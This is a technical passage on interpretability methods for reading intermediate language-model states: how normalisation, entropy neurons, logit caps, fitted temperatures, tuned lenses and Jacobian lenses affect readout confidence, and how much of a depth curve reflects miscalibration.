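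The stream's growth still affects the logits indirectly, because a vector of a given length rotates a longer stream less. A layer that adds a vector one tenth as long as the stream can rotate it by at most about six degrees. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that in Llama 3.1 70B, the lengths of the added vectors relative to the stream drop sharply near the middle of the network and stay much smaller afterwards, except in the last few layers. Those last layers can therefore change the visible share much more than the layers just before them.

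A few entries of the state, known as massive activations, are far larger than the rest. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) notes that they can dominate the length of the state but stay roughly constant across inputs. If they lie in directions that barely affect the logits, they take up part of the fixed length $\sqrt d$ that the state has after normalisation, and so reduce the logits by a similar factor for every input. A normalised readout could therefore become flatter at a layer where massive activations appear, even if the part of the raw state that affects the logits has not changed.

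### Leaving out the final normalisation

Some logit-lens formulas multiply the raw state by the unembedding, as in *LLM Microscope* (2025). For a model with RMSNorm and all gains equal to one, the effect is exact:

$$W_U h = \frac{\|h\|}{\sqrt d}\; W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h).$$

The raw readout is the normalised readout at an inverse temperature of $\|h\|/\sqrt d$. If the norm of the residual stream grows as $\sqrt L$, this factor doubles between layer 16 and layer 64. Confidence would then rise even if the direction of the state stayed the same.

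Pre-norm training does little to keep this factor constant. As *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) points out, each block of a pre-norm model receives a normalised input, so what it computes depends much more on the state's direction than on its length. The length can therefore drift from layer to layer with little effect on the model's predictions.

Within a layer, state lengths are similar at most positions, but the first token of a text is an exception. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured state lengths in GPT-2 Medium in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. At layer 3 (counting from zero), the length at the first position jumped from about 500 to 3,600, close to ten times the length at other positions. An unnormalised readout would therefore use an inverse temperature almost ten times as high for the first token as for the others.

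A fitted temperature for each layer can correct the average length, but it cannot replace the rest of the final normalisation. Omitting the gains changes the relative weight of the entries, which can reorder the tokens. Omitting LayerNorm's mean subtraction can also reorder them, because it adds to each logit the mean $\mu$ times the sum of the token's row, and that sum differs between tokens.

### Gains, centring and capped logits

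If every gain were 2, the gains would double all the logits (apart from the offset term) and act as a temperature of 0.5. Real gains differ between entries, so their effect depends on the direction of the state. For example, if a state has two entries with gains of 2 and 0.5, the vectors $(1.41, 0)$ and $(0, 1.41)$ start with the same length, but multiplying by the gains makes the first four times as long as the second. Training fitted the gains to final states. An intermediate state whose large entries are multiplied by small gains will have smaller logits than its length suggests.

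The order of operations also matters to anyone who rebuilds a readout by hand. Suppose one divides the state by its root mean square first and subtracts the mean afterwards. The result points in the right direction but is too short by a factor of

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\mu^2+\sigma^2}}.$$

When the mean is as large as the standard deviation, this factor is 0.71, so the mistake is equivalent to a temperature of 1.41. Researchers can make a similar mistake when they simplify a model by moving the normalisation's parameters into the unembedding. They must multiply each row by the gains before subtracting the row's mean, because the reverse order changes the logits.

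Fixed weights cannot absorb the division by $\sigma$, because $\sigma$ depends on the state. Researchers who attribute a logit to individual components often treat $\sigma$ as a constant anyway. Baroni and colleagues tested this shortcut on the attention heads of GPT-2 Small, measuring each head's effect on the logit of the correct token. The shortcut's estimates were off by 49% of the average true effect. A component can change logits substantially through its contribution to $\sigma$, even when its direct contribution is small.

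Some models also limit the size of the logits after the unembedding. The technical report for Google's open-weight *Gemma 2* (2024) gives the formula

$$z \leftarrow 30\,\tanh(z/30),$$

which keeps every final logit between −30 and 30. Tokens keep their order, but large logits shrink proportionally more than small ones, so the cap is not a temperature. It also removes the softmax's indifference to adding a constant. Logits of 10 and 5 become 9.6 and 5.0, a gap of 4.7. Logits of 30 and 25 become 22.8 and 20.5, a gap of only 2.4. Both pairs started with a gap of 5, but the odds between the two tokens are now about 109 to 1 in the first pair and 11 to 1 in the second.

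A logit lens that leaves out the cap therefore compares uncapped intermediate logits with capped final ones. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) tested how well a linear approximation predicts the effects of changing a model's internal states. The approximation's median error was 28% on Gemma 2's two-label tasks, compared with 2.1–5.6% in models without a cap. The cap accounted for most of this difference, though the final normalisation also made the logits change nonlinearly.

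### How entropy neurons lower confidence

A state can also gain length in directions that barely affect the logits, and the normalisation then shrinks its components in all other directions. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found neurons that add length in this way in the last layer of several language models. A neuron here is one unit of the feedforward network. The network multiplies the neuron's output vector, which is fixed after training, by its activation, which depends on the input, and adds the result to the residual stream.

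Earlier studies found some neurons in GPT-2 with very long output vectors but little direct effect on the logits. Training usually penalises large weights, so it would be strange for these neurons to keep them if they did nothing. One of the studies named them entropy neurons, because changing their activations altered the entropy of the output more than changing the activations of other neurons did.

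To find them in GPT-2 Small, Stolfo and colleagues looked for final-layer neurons with a long output vector $w_{\text{out}}$ and a nearly uniform effect on the logits. They measured uniformity by the variance, across the vocabulary, of the cosine between $w_{\text{out}}$ and each token's row. A low variance means the neuron adds almost the same amount to every logit, which leaves the probabilities nearly unchanged. They picked six neurons for closer study.

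The unembedding of GPT-2 Small has 768 singular values, which drop sharply around the 755th, leaving roughly the last dozen close to zero. The output vectors of the six neurons lie almost entirely in the space spanned by the corresponding directions in the model's states, which the paper calls an effective null space. A large activation of one of these neurons therefore makes the state longer but has almost no direct effect on the logits.

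The effect comes from the final normalisation. If a state has length $R$ after centring and a neuron adds a perpendicular vector of length $a$ in the null space, the new length is $\sqrt{R^2+a^2}$. Since LayerNorm restores the total to $\sqrt d$, it multiplies the visible part of the state, and with it the logits, by

$$\beta = \frac{R}{\sqrt{R^2+a^2}}.$$

If the added vector is 1.73 times as long as the state, the logits halve, which acts like a temperature of 2. If the state already has a component in the null space, the neuron can also cancel some of it, which shortens the state and sharpens the output.

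LayerNorm's offset $b$ makes this slightly different from a pure temperature. The term $w_i\cdot b$ does not shrink with the rest of the logit, so as $a$ grows, the output approaches a fixed distribution set by the offset instead of a uniform one. This can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first.

### Testing the mechanism

To check that the effect passes through the normalisation, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average value and measured how much the model's loss changed. They then repeated this with the denominator of the final LayerNorm held at its original value, which left only the direct effect on the logits. They used 25,600 tokens of web text and compared the six entropy neurons with 100 random neurons from the same layer. For the random neurons, the two results did not differ significantly. For the entropy neurons, holding the denominator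 fixed removed much of the effect, and in some cases nearly all of it.

Neurons of this kind also appear in larger models, but the mechanism explains less of their effect in some of them. About 80% of the effect of the strongest ones passes through the normalisation in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, compared with only 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, may be one cause of the variation. Of two versions of Pythia 160M that differed only in dropout, the one trained with it had lower singular values, especially among the ten or so smallest.

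In the clearest experiments, Stolfo and colleagues repeated 100 tokens of web text so that GPT-2 Small could predict the second half by copying the first. Loss and entropy fell sharply once the repetition began, while the activation of entropy neuron 2378 rose. When they held that neuron at its average activation from the first half, entropy in the second half fell by up to a further 70%, which shows that the neuron had been limiting the model's confidence. On natural text that repeated a six-token phrase, the reduction was up to 20%.

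This reduction in confidence slightly raises the loss when the model's top token is correct and greatly lowers it when the model is confidently wrong. But not all six neurons reduce confidence. Holding two of the others at their averages on the repeated text slightly raised entropy. Another, number 2870, is most active on the first few tokens of a repetition, when the text might still diverge from the earlier passage. For example, after "Mr. Smith", a second "Mr." could introduce someone else.

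Stolfo and colleagues traced part of neuron 2378's activation to induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. When they forced the strongest induction head to attend only to the first token of the text, its usual target when there is nothing to copy, the neuron's average activation fell from about 9 to about 4. When they instead replaced the head's output with its average output during repetition, the activation fell only to about 8. So the neuron responds mainly to repetition and much less to which token comes next.

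### Token-frequency neurons

The same study identified another way of changing confidence. When a language model is uncertain, its output tends to resemble the overall frequencies of tokens in text. In Pythia 410M, the entropy of the output had a correlation of −0.63 with the KL divergence from the token frequencies to the output. Some final-layer neurons control this resemblance by adding to each logit an amount proportional to the logarithm of the token's frequency. If $r_i$ is the frequency of token $i$ and $c$ is the strength of the push, the new probabilities are

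$$p_i' \propto p_i\, r_i^{\,c}.$$

This can change the ranking. Suppose a rare word has three times the probability of a word that is 100 times as common. A push of $c = 0.5$ multiplies the odds in favour of the common word by ten, which puts it ahead, and no change in temperature could do that. If we split KL divergence into a temperature part and a remainder, at least some of such a shift would fall in the remainder.

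To test these neurons, Stolfo and colleagues replaced their activations with averages but restored the logits' original component along the frequency direction. For five selected neurons, restoring this component removed a substantial part of the replacement's effect on the loss. Pythia on average predicts common tokens even more often than they occur, so neuron 417 moves its output closer to the token frequencies by suppressing those tokens. The neuron tends to raise entropy on ordinary text but lowered it on repeated text, where holding its activation at the average raised entropy.

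### Later evidence on entropy neurons

If entropy neurons work through the normalisation, they should stop working without it. Baroni and colleagues tested this by removing LayerNorm from GPT-2. They replaced the standard deviation with a fixed average, one normalisation step at a time, and continued training the model between replacements. The loss hardly changed, but the models became overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, average output entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and the expected calibration error rose from about 0.019 to 0.034.

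Replacing the activations of the three strongest entropy neurons with averages raised the loss in the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect in the version without LayerNorm. This is strong evidence for the mechanism, although Baroni and colleagues suspect that disabling these neurons explains only part of the overconfidence. The model's other components also received inputs that varied more in size.

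Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) found in *Context Copying Modulation* that long output vectors are not essential. In Llama-3-8B, the neurons whose outputs lie mostly in the null space have shorter output vectors than other neurons. They also showed that the effect of these neurons is not purely one of temperature. They gave models prompts that contradicted what the models had learned, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of", and always took the top token, which a change of temperature cannot alter.

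Replacing the activations of 12 entropy neurons in Phi-1.5 with averages changed a few of the model's answers. Among prompts where the model had given neither the false answer in the prompt nor the answer it had learned, 2.5% switched to the false answer, compared with 0.3% for random neurons. Among prompts where it had given the learned answer, 0.4% switched to the false answer, compared with 0.2% for random neurons. So for most inputs, treating these neurons as a temperature control is a good approximation.

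Entropy neurons can make entropy a poor guide to correctness. *INTRYGUE* (Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2026) studied models that answer questions using supplied documents. Induction heads help such a model copy the right answer, which lowers entropy, but they also activate entropy neurons, which raise it. A correct answer copied from a document can therefore have fairly high entropy. Replacing the activations of 30 entropy neurons with averages consistently lowered entropy, while doing the same to 50 random neurons had almost no effect.

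Training a model to be a chatbot often changes its confidence but seems to leave its entropy neurons in place. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared models before and after this training, found nearly the same entropy neurons with very similar weights, and concluded that these neurons cannot explain the change in confidence. That conclusion may be too strong, because the comparison covered the neurons' weights, and a neuron with the same output vector can still have a larger or smaller effect if its activation changes.

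### Readouts taken before the last layer

The entropy neurons in these studies are in the feedforward network of the last layer. A logit lens applied to any earlier state therefore leaves out their adjustment to the scale, which the model's output includes. It leaves out even their average contribution, which the experiments above kept in place.

On repeated text, a readout just before the last feedforward network could have much lower entropy than the output. Entropy plotted over depth would then rise at the end, although the top token had not changed. *Calibration Across Layers* (Joshi, Ahmad and Modi, 2025) reports a broadly similar late phase, in which confidence changes after accuracy has levelled off.

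Because this adjustment depends on the input, a single temperature per layer can correct it only on average. For example, neuron 2378 is much more active on repeated text than elsewhere. Its effect alone would make a temperature fitted on ordinary text too low for repeated text, so the corrected readout would still be too confident there.

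## Correcting a readout with fitted temperatures and learned lenses

A fitted temperature is the simplest correction for scale, since it adds one parameter per layer and doesn't change the ranking of the tokens. Learned lenses add far more parameters, so they can correct more than scale, but this makes it harder to tell how much of the improvement came from correcting scale.

### Fitting one temperature per layer

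The same procedure works for the logit lens, an early exit or a probe:

1. Take examples that neither the model nor the readout saw in training. Divide them into a fitting set and a test set, keeping each document whole, because neighbouring tokens in a document resemble each other.
2. Run the model on the fitting set. At each position $t$, compute the logits $z_t$ that the readout gives at layer $\ell$.
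3. Choose a target, either the true answer or the model's final distribution, and a loss that measures the mismatch.
4. Find the $\beta$ that minimises the average loss when it multiplies every $z_t$. The fitted temperature is $T_\ell = 1/\beta$.
5. Divide the test set's logits by $T_\ell$, compute entropy, confidence and divergence from them, and report the raw values alongside.

One then repeats this for every layer. The last layer is a check on the code, because fitting the logit lens there to the model's own output must give a temperature of 1. Any other value suggests the readout leaves out a step, such as a cap on the logits.

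With log-loss, which has at most one minimum in $\beta$, step 4 is easy. Write $a_t$ for the logit that the target favours. For true labels, this is the logit of the correct token. For the final distribution $p_t$, it is the average $E_{p_t}[z_t]$. Newton's method then repeats the update

$$\beta \leftarrow \beta - \frac{\sum_t \big(E_\beta[z_t] - a_t\big)}{\sum_t \mathrm{Var}_\beta(z_t)},$$

which usually settles within a few steps. If it pushes $\beta$ to zero or below, no positive temperature fits, and that is the result to report.

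*Layer-Stack Temperature Scaling* (Khalifa, Mozer and colleagues, 2022) explains that the loss should be a proper scoring rule, meaning that the true probabilities minimise its average. Log-loss and the Brier score, which uses squared error, are both proper scoring rules. A single temperature usually can't reach the true probabilities, so fitting with these two losses may give different temperatures. Log-loss gives the heavier penalty when the readout assigned a tiny probability to what happened, so a few confident mistakes can raise the fitted temperature a lot. ECE is a poor choice of loss because it depends on the number of bins. In one of the paper's examples, a predictor that classifies all four data points correctly has a worse ECE than a clearly inferior one.

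### True labels or the final output

Fitting the temperature to true labels makes the readout's confidence match how often it is right, as closely as one number can. Fitting it to the final distribution instead brings the readout as close as possible to the model's output. The two fits differ only in $a_t$. If the real next tokens occur as often as the model's final probabilities imply, both fits have the same average $a_t$ and therefore the same temperature. A difference between the two temperatures is therefore a sign that the model's output is miscalibrated.

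Suppose a task has two possible answers. On every input, an intermediate readout gives one answer a logit margin of 1 over the other, which is a confidence of 73%. The final layer gives the same answer a margin of 3, a confidence of 95%, and that answer is correct 80% of the time. To match the labels, the intermediate margin must grow to 1.39, the log-odds of 80%, so the fitted temperature is 0.72. To match the final output, it must grow to 3, which takes a temperature of 0.33. If the answer were correct only 65% of the time, the temperature fitted to the labels would be 1.6, which would flatten the readout, while the temperature fitted to the final output would still sharpen it.

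The appropriate target depends on the claim. If the claim is that a model has settled on its answer by layer 20, the readout should be fitted to the model's output, because that is what layer 20 is being compared with. Labels are needed to support a claim that the state at layer 20 reveals whether the answer is correct.

Fitting a temperature to labels and fitting it to the full model's probabilities can give nearly the same correction. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of how small a decision-making model can get before its decisions change, deleted layers and then fitted a temperature each way, holding out one dataset at a time for testing. With six layers deleted, fitting to labels reduced ECE from 39.2% to 2.8%, and fitting to the full model's probabilities reduced it to 3.6%. The full model's own ECE was 5.9%, so its probabilities were a reasonable substitute for labels. The two methods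 stayed within 1.3 percentage points of each other with up to ten layers deleted. With twelve deleted, ECE was still 28.4% after fitting, because the model was by then making different decisions, which a temperature cannot change back.

### One temperature for a layer, a domain or a token

One temperature per layer suits claims about a layer's average behaviour, but it can be wrong for particular kinds of text. Khalifa and colleagues note that temperature scaling can fail when the test data differ even modestly from the fitting data. For one model, Dau and colleagues found that miscalibration accounted for 41.4% of the apparent harm from removing layers on general web text, but 29.9% on mathematical text.

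Fitting a separate temperature for each domain helps if the domains are broad categories such as news, code and mathematics. But if the categories track difficulty, fitting one temperature to easy questions and another to hard ones removes part of the difference in confidence that the researcher set out to measure.

Fitting a separate temperature to every token is the extreme case of this fault. Suppose an intermediate layer gives logits $(2,1,0,0)$ at two positions, while the final logits are $(8,4,0,0)$ at one and $(1,0.5,0,0)$ at the other. Temperatures of 0.25 and 2 make the readout match the final output exactly, with confidences of 98% and 43%. But the layer's logits are identical at both positions, so they don't distinguish the easy token from the hard one. That distinction comes from the temperatures, which were fitted to the final output. A shared temperature would give both positions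 the same confidence, which describes this readout accurately.

A shared temperature, by contrast, leaves some differences of scale uncorrected. A compromise is to let the temperature vary by token but compute it only from the state at the layer being read. It can then adjust to the size of the logits at each position without using information computed by later layers.

The method that Khalifa and colleagues propose also has one number per layer, but these numbers are not temperatures in the same sense. They train a linear probe at each intermediate layer of an image classifier and add up the logits:

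$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(\sum_k \beta_k z^{(k)}\Big), \qquad \beta_k \ge 0.$$

The fit starts with all the weight on the last layer, which is ordinary classification, and then adjusts all the weights together to predict the true labels on the held-out data. In the paper's CIFAR-100 examples, this gave a lower log-loss and ECE than rescaling the last layer alone, even though the last layer was the most accurate. A layer's weight is a poor guide to how sharp its readout is. For example, if two layers gave identical logits, the fit could split one weight between them in any way without changing the predictions.

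### Minimising the divergence over temperature

Sometimes the temperature itself is of no interest and one only wants a comparison that does not depend on it. Tan, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *DEVBENCH*, faced this problem when they compared vision–language models with children and adults. In one of their tasks, a participant hears a word such as "swordfish" and chooses among four pictures. The model gives each picture a matching score, but nothing fixes the scale of these scores relative to human choices. They therefore took the smallest divergence that any scale could achieve:

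$$D^* = \min_\beta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(h_t \,\|\, \mathrm{softmax}(\beta m_t)\big),$$

where $h_t$ is the distribution of human choices on trial $t$ and $m_t$ holds the model's scores. The minimum is outside the average, so all the trials in a comparison share one $\beta$, and the fit cannot adjust the model's confidence trial by trial.

Applying this to a layer means replacing the human choices with the model's final distribution and the scores with the layer's logits. The result is the divergence that remains after fitting the temperature. It can't exceed the divergence of a uniform guess, because $\beta = 0$ gives that guess and the best $\beta$ can't do worse. On the picture task, the best model scored 0.179, and two halves of the human participants differed from each other by 0.091. A model trained on images from infants' head-mounted cameras scored 0.740, the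 same as a model with random weights, probably because the fit flattened both almost to a uniform guess.

This limit lets us express a layer's progress as a percentage. In the earlier four-token example with the wrong runner-up, the remaining divergence was 0.179 nats, compared with 0.871 for a uniform guess, so the layer had closed 79% of the gap. For language, the uniform guess is a weak baseline, since a readout that always gave the overall frequencies of tokens would easily beat it without using the context.

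When there are only two possible answers, correlating log-odds avoids the need to fit anything. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael et al., 2026) compares models by the squared correlation $r^2$ of their log-odds over many inputs. This measure ignores scale, so $r^2$ is 1 if one model's log-odds are always three times the other's. The same calculation could compare an intermediate layer with the output. But $r^2$ also ignores a constant preference for one answer, and even a reversed sign, so a layer that consistently favoured the wrong answer could score well. Much of a high $r^2$ can also come from agreement about which answer is right. In that paper, the $r^2$ between Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o was 0.66 on a set of yes-or-no questions, but only 0.42 and 0.35 when the questions were split by correct answer.

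### Standardising the logits

Another method uses the spread of the logits themselves as the temperature. Sun, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Logit Standardization in Knowledge Distillation*, developed it for training a small "student" network to imitate a larger "teacher". For each input, they subtract the mean logit $\bar z$ and divide by the standard deviation $s$:

$$z_i \leftarrow \frac{z_i - \bar z}{s\,\tau},$$

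where $\tau$ is a base temperature chosen by the user. Without this step, a student can match the teacher's probabilities only if its logits have the same standard deviation. Sun and colleagues argue that this is an unnecessary burden on a small network, which could learn how the classes relate to each other without reproducing the size of the teacher's logits.

They support it by deriving the softmax from the principle of maximum entropy, with the inverse temperature as a Lagrange multiplier. They say this multiplier is free to take different values for different inputs and networks. That claim is doubtful, because a constraint on the mean logit determines the multiplier, just as matching mean logits determined $\beta^*$ earlier. But the practical case for standardising does not depend on the derivation.

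Standardising is useful for readouts because it needs no target or held-out data. With $\tau = 1$, it gives the logits $(4,2,0,0)$ and $(2,1,0,0)$ the same confidence of 68%, where they previously had 85% and 61%. But with only two possible answers, the standardised logits are always 1 and −1, so every input has a confidence of 88%, however clear it was.

Standardising can distort confidence when the vocabulary is large. The standard deviation gives all 50,257 of GPT-2's tokens equal weight, so it depends mostly on the thousands that have almost no chance of coming next. If two layers match on the leading candidates but differ in how widely they spread the logits of unlikely tokens, standardising will make their confidence differ when it did not before. A fitted temperature is less affected, because its loss depends on tokens in proportion to their probability.

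### The tuned lens

The logit lens assumes that the remaining layers add nothing. Belrose and colleagues point out that this can give the unembedding an unusual input, since what those layers add may be far from zero on average. Their first repair is to add a learned constant vector $b_\ell$ in place of the missing layers. The second is to multiply the state by a learned matrix $A_\ell$, because the directions in which states vary most change from layer to layer. Together these make the tuned lens:

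$$q_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big).$$

Training keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts only $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$, separately for each layer, to minimise the average of $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q_\ell)$, where $p$ is the model's final output distribution. Belrose and colleagues preferred this target to true labels because a probe trained on labels might learn to solve the task itself, using information the model does not use.

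Each $A_\ell$ starts as the identity matrix and each $b_\ell$ starts at zero, so before training the tuned lens is the same as the logit lens. Training took 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, or about 66 million tokens. The tuned lens then predicted text better than the logit lens throughout. On a sample passage, the tuned lens gave interpretable output for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21, while the logit lens did not.

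One of the paper's experiments is evidence that the tuned lens corrects more than temperature, which could by itself account for a lower log-loss. Belrose and colleagues altered states inside Pythia 160M and compared the resulting change in each lens's log-probabilities with the change in the model's actual output. They measured agreement with a form of cosine similarity, which depends only on the direction of each change, so multiplying a lens's logits by a constant would not affect its score. The tuned lens scored somewhat higher than the logit lens at every layer.

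### How the tuned lens changes sharpness

The tuned lens cannot sharpen a flat readout by learning a larger $A_\ell$, because the final normalisation comes after the affine map. Doubling both $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ therefore leaves the readout almost unchanged.

The lens has to change the state's direction to sharpen or flatten the readout. Suppose 10% of a state's squared length lies in directions that the unembedding uses. If $A_\ell$ shrinks the rest of the state to a third of its length, the share in those directions rises to 50%. The normalisation then makes the logits 2.24 times as large, equivalent to a temperature of 0.45. $A_\ell$ can flatten the readout by shrinking the part in those directions instead.

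The constant $b_\ell$ can also flatten the readout by adding length in directions that barely affect the logits, as entropy neurons do in the last layer. This effect is smaller when the state is longer. If $b_\ell$ is perpendicular to a state of the same length, the logits fall to 71% of their size, but only to 89% if the state is twice as long. The tuned lens can therefore depend on the length of the residual stream, while the ordinary logit lens does not because the normalisation removes that length.

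A tuned lens is trained to minimise its divergence from the model's final distribution, so a well-trained one should need little further correction. A temperature fitted on top of it, with the same distribution as the target, should be close to 1 on text like the training text. This is an easy test to run before comparing tuned-lens entropy between layers. It doesn't measure calibration against true labels, because a lens trained to match an overconfident model will be overconfident too.

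### Bias towards particular tokens

Some errors of the logit lens are unrelated to sharpness. One is a bias in the average probability it gives each token. To measure this, Belrose and colleagues averaged each token's probability over all positions in a large sample of text, then calculated the KL divergence between the averages for the final output and those for the lens at each layer. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the bias was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers, even though they passed the state through the model's last layer before reading it. By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits, despite the models' very different sizes. The tuned lens was much less biased.

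A temperature cannot remove a lens's bias toward particular tokens. Suppose the model's output is almost always A in one context and B in another, and the lens gives the tokens A, B and C the logits $(2,0,5)$ in the first context and $(0,2,5)$ in the second. C ranks first in both contexts at any temperature, and even an extremely high temperature only reduces its probability to about a third. Subtracting 5 from C's logit in every context puts A first in the first context and B first in the second. The constant $b_\ell$ in the tuned lens can make roughly this correction.

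Temperature may still account for part of the 4 to 5 bits, because a flat readout also has a large bias by this measure. A uniform distribution over GPT-Neo's 50,257 tokens has an entropy of 15.6 bits. If the model's average output has an entropy of 11 bits, which is plausible for English text, a uniform readout would have a bias of 4.6 bits without favouring any token. Two other models, BLOOM 560M and OPT-125M, provide better evidence that the lens favours the wrong tokens. In more than half of their layers, the lens's top token was often the token the model had just read, which temperature can't explain because it doesn't change the order in which tokens are ranked.

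Fitting a temperature alone, then a constant $b_\ell$ alone, and then the full lens would show how much each correction contributes. Belrose and colleagues define the constant-only version, but they don't compare the full lens with it or with a fitted temperature in the main text or the appendices. The full lens's advantage over the logit lens therefore mixes the effects of changes in scale, in average token preferences and in the directions it reads.

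Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compared the tuned lens with the logit lens on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two gave very different distributions in roughly the first third of the layers. The difference nearly vanished when they removed the tuned lens's constant, a vector that is the same for every input. The improvement in those layers therefore came from the constant, and the learned matrix contributed almost nothing. A confidence curve from the tuned lens there probably reflects which tokens are common more than what the model has computed from the text.

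### The Jacobian lens

The same paper introduces a lens that involves no fitting to probabilities. Gurnee and colleagues calculate how a small change to the state at layer $\ell$ would change the final state, at the same position and at all later ones. They average these derivatives over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens to get one matrix for each layer:

$$J_\ell = E\!\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

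The readout is $\mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$, which has the same form as the tuned lens without its constant term. Its top tokens are words that the state makes the model more likely to produce, now or later in the text.

Nothing in the Jacobian lens sets how sharp its probabilities are, because normalisation removes the overall size of $J_\ell$ and no loss compares the result with labels or with the model's output. Measured by KL divergence, the tuned lens matched Sonnet 4.5's next-token distribution best and the Jacobian lens matched it worst, behind even the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues do not consider this a defect, since they use the lens mainly to rank tokens. On six sets of prompts that required the model to infer an unstated concept, the Jacobian lens ranked that concept higher than the other two lenses did. Its ranks can therefore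 be informative even though its probabilities do not measure confidence.

A tuned lens can give a confident, well-calibrated prediction at a layer where the model is still working on an intermediate step. This is because it is trained to use any statistical clue to the output, whether or not the model has done the reasoning yet. In the comparison, on a question that Sonnet 4.5 answers with "red", the tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the way through the network onwards, while the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" as depth increased.

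An independent test on GPT-2 Small and Medium found that the logit lens beat the Jacobian lens at nearly every layer in ranking the model's final predicted token. This agrees with the weakness reported for Sonnet 4.5. That weakness doesn't explain as easily why the Jacobian lens also did worse at predicting tokens up to five places ahead, but the test used at most 150 passages, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, which is a small model. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports that the core claims replicated on Qwen 3.6 27B, a much larger model. Neither result is a reason to treat the Jacobian lens's probabilities as calibrated.

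Gurnee and colleagues found that including the model's last block in the derivatives sometimes made the readouts noisier. They suggest that this block may specialise in calibrating next-token predictions, which would fit the discovery of entropy neurons in the last layer of other models.

### When scale carries information

The main objection to all of these corrections is that the scale may carry information about the model's confidence. Entropy neurons adjust the scale of a model's final logits depending on the input. If earlier layers do something similar, small logits at layer 20 could reflect real uncertainty, and recalibration would make the readout look too confident.

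How serious this is depends on the correction. A single temperature per layer multiplies the logits at every position by the same factor, so if one input's logits were half as large as another's, they remain half as large. This preserves doubt that appears as a difference between inputs, although inputs with similar confidence may change order when ranked by confidence if there are more than two options. Standardising completely removes these differences in logit size, and a temperature fitted to each token replaces them with differences taken from the final layer.

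A shared temperature removes the layer's average scale, which is meaningful wherever training has acted on it. Ordinary training acts on the scale of the final layer, so if a fit to true labels gives a temperature of 1.5 there, the model is overconfident, and a study of the model's outputs should report that overconfidence rather than correct it. Training can also act on the scale of earlier layers. In models that Dau and colleagues trained at varying depths, the fitted temperature stayed near 1 at all of those depths.

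Training does not set the scale of the lens's logits at layer 20 of an ordinary model. But later components still receive the direction of the state, and the share of it that the unembedding reads might influence them. One could test this by changing that share without changing the ranking of the tokens, then checking whether the model's final confidence changes. Stolfo and colleagues ran similar experiments in the last layer, but their result does not necessarily apply to the middle of the network.

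Whether differences in scale between inputs carry information is easier to check. Let $s_t$ be the standard deviation of the logits at position $t$, and give each position the temperature

$$T_t = \tau\, s_t^{\,\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0$ every position has the same temperature, so the differences in scale remain. With $\gamma = 1$ the formula standardises the logits, which removes those differences. Fitting $\tau$ and $\gamma$ to true labels on held-out data shows which treatment predicts better. If the fitted $\gamma$ is near zero, inputs with larger logits are more predictable, by about as much as the readout implies, and standardising would discard that information. If it is near one, the differences in scale are mostly noise.

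## How much of a depth curve is miscalibration

A depth curve plots a model's prediction loss against the number of layers kept. Researchers run only the first few layers, pass the result straight to the final normalisation and unembedding, and measure the loss on held-out text, then repeat this with more layers. If the loss keeps falling, they usually conclude that the model makes good use of its depth. Studies of layer pruning, which removes layers to reduce the compute a model needs, rely on such curves, as do studies of recurrent models, which apply the same layers several times.

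But shortening a model can also leave its logits at the wrong scale, which raises the loss even when the model ranks the tokens correctly. Dau and colleagues asked how much of the drop in a depth curve disappears once each depth has its own fitted temperature.

### Giving each depth its own temperature

They mainly studied Sona, a recurrent language model with 542.8 million parameters that they had trained for mathematics. It has 16 ordinary layers followed by two blocks, each applied four times, for a total of eight block applications. They stopped the model after 1, 2, 4 or 8 applications and measured the average log-loss on 125,100 tokens from 200 documents.

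Let $L(k)$ be the loss after $k$ applications and $L_T(k)$ the loss after fitting a temperature at that depth. The calibration share is the part of the gap between the shortest and the full model that refitting removes:

$$\text{share} = 1 - \frac{L_T(1) - L_T(8)}{L(1) - L(8)}.$$

| Block applications | Raw loss (nats) | Fitted temperature | Recalibrated loss (nats) | Next-token accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
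| 1 | 2.64 | 1.45 | 2.26 | 59.6% |
| 2 | 2.42 | 1.48 | 2.05 | 62.0% |
| 4 | 2.12 | 1.43 | 1.85 | 64.4% |
| 8 | 1.22 | 0.91 | 1.20 | 71.5% |

The raw gap was 1.4251 nats. Recalibration reduced it to 1.0599 nats, a calibration share of 25.6%, so most of the gap remains. The 12-point rise in accuracy is also unchanged, because temperature does not affect accuracy. The share measures only a difference between two depths, so a model equally miscalibrated at both would have a share of zero.

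Another of their controls tested whether the remaining improvement came from new computation. They ran Sona's first iteration eight times, so the model applied blocks the usual number of times but performed only one distinct step. The loss was 1.96, compared with 2.64 when that step ran once. By this measure, 47.9% of the gap closes without any new kind of computation. Using all four distinct iterations of the first block did not help further, and the rest of the improvement came when the second block ran. The 47.9% can't be added to the calibration share, because repeating a step may also bring the state closer to the states the unembedding was trained on.

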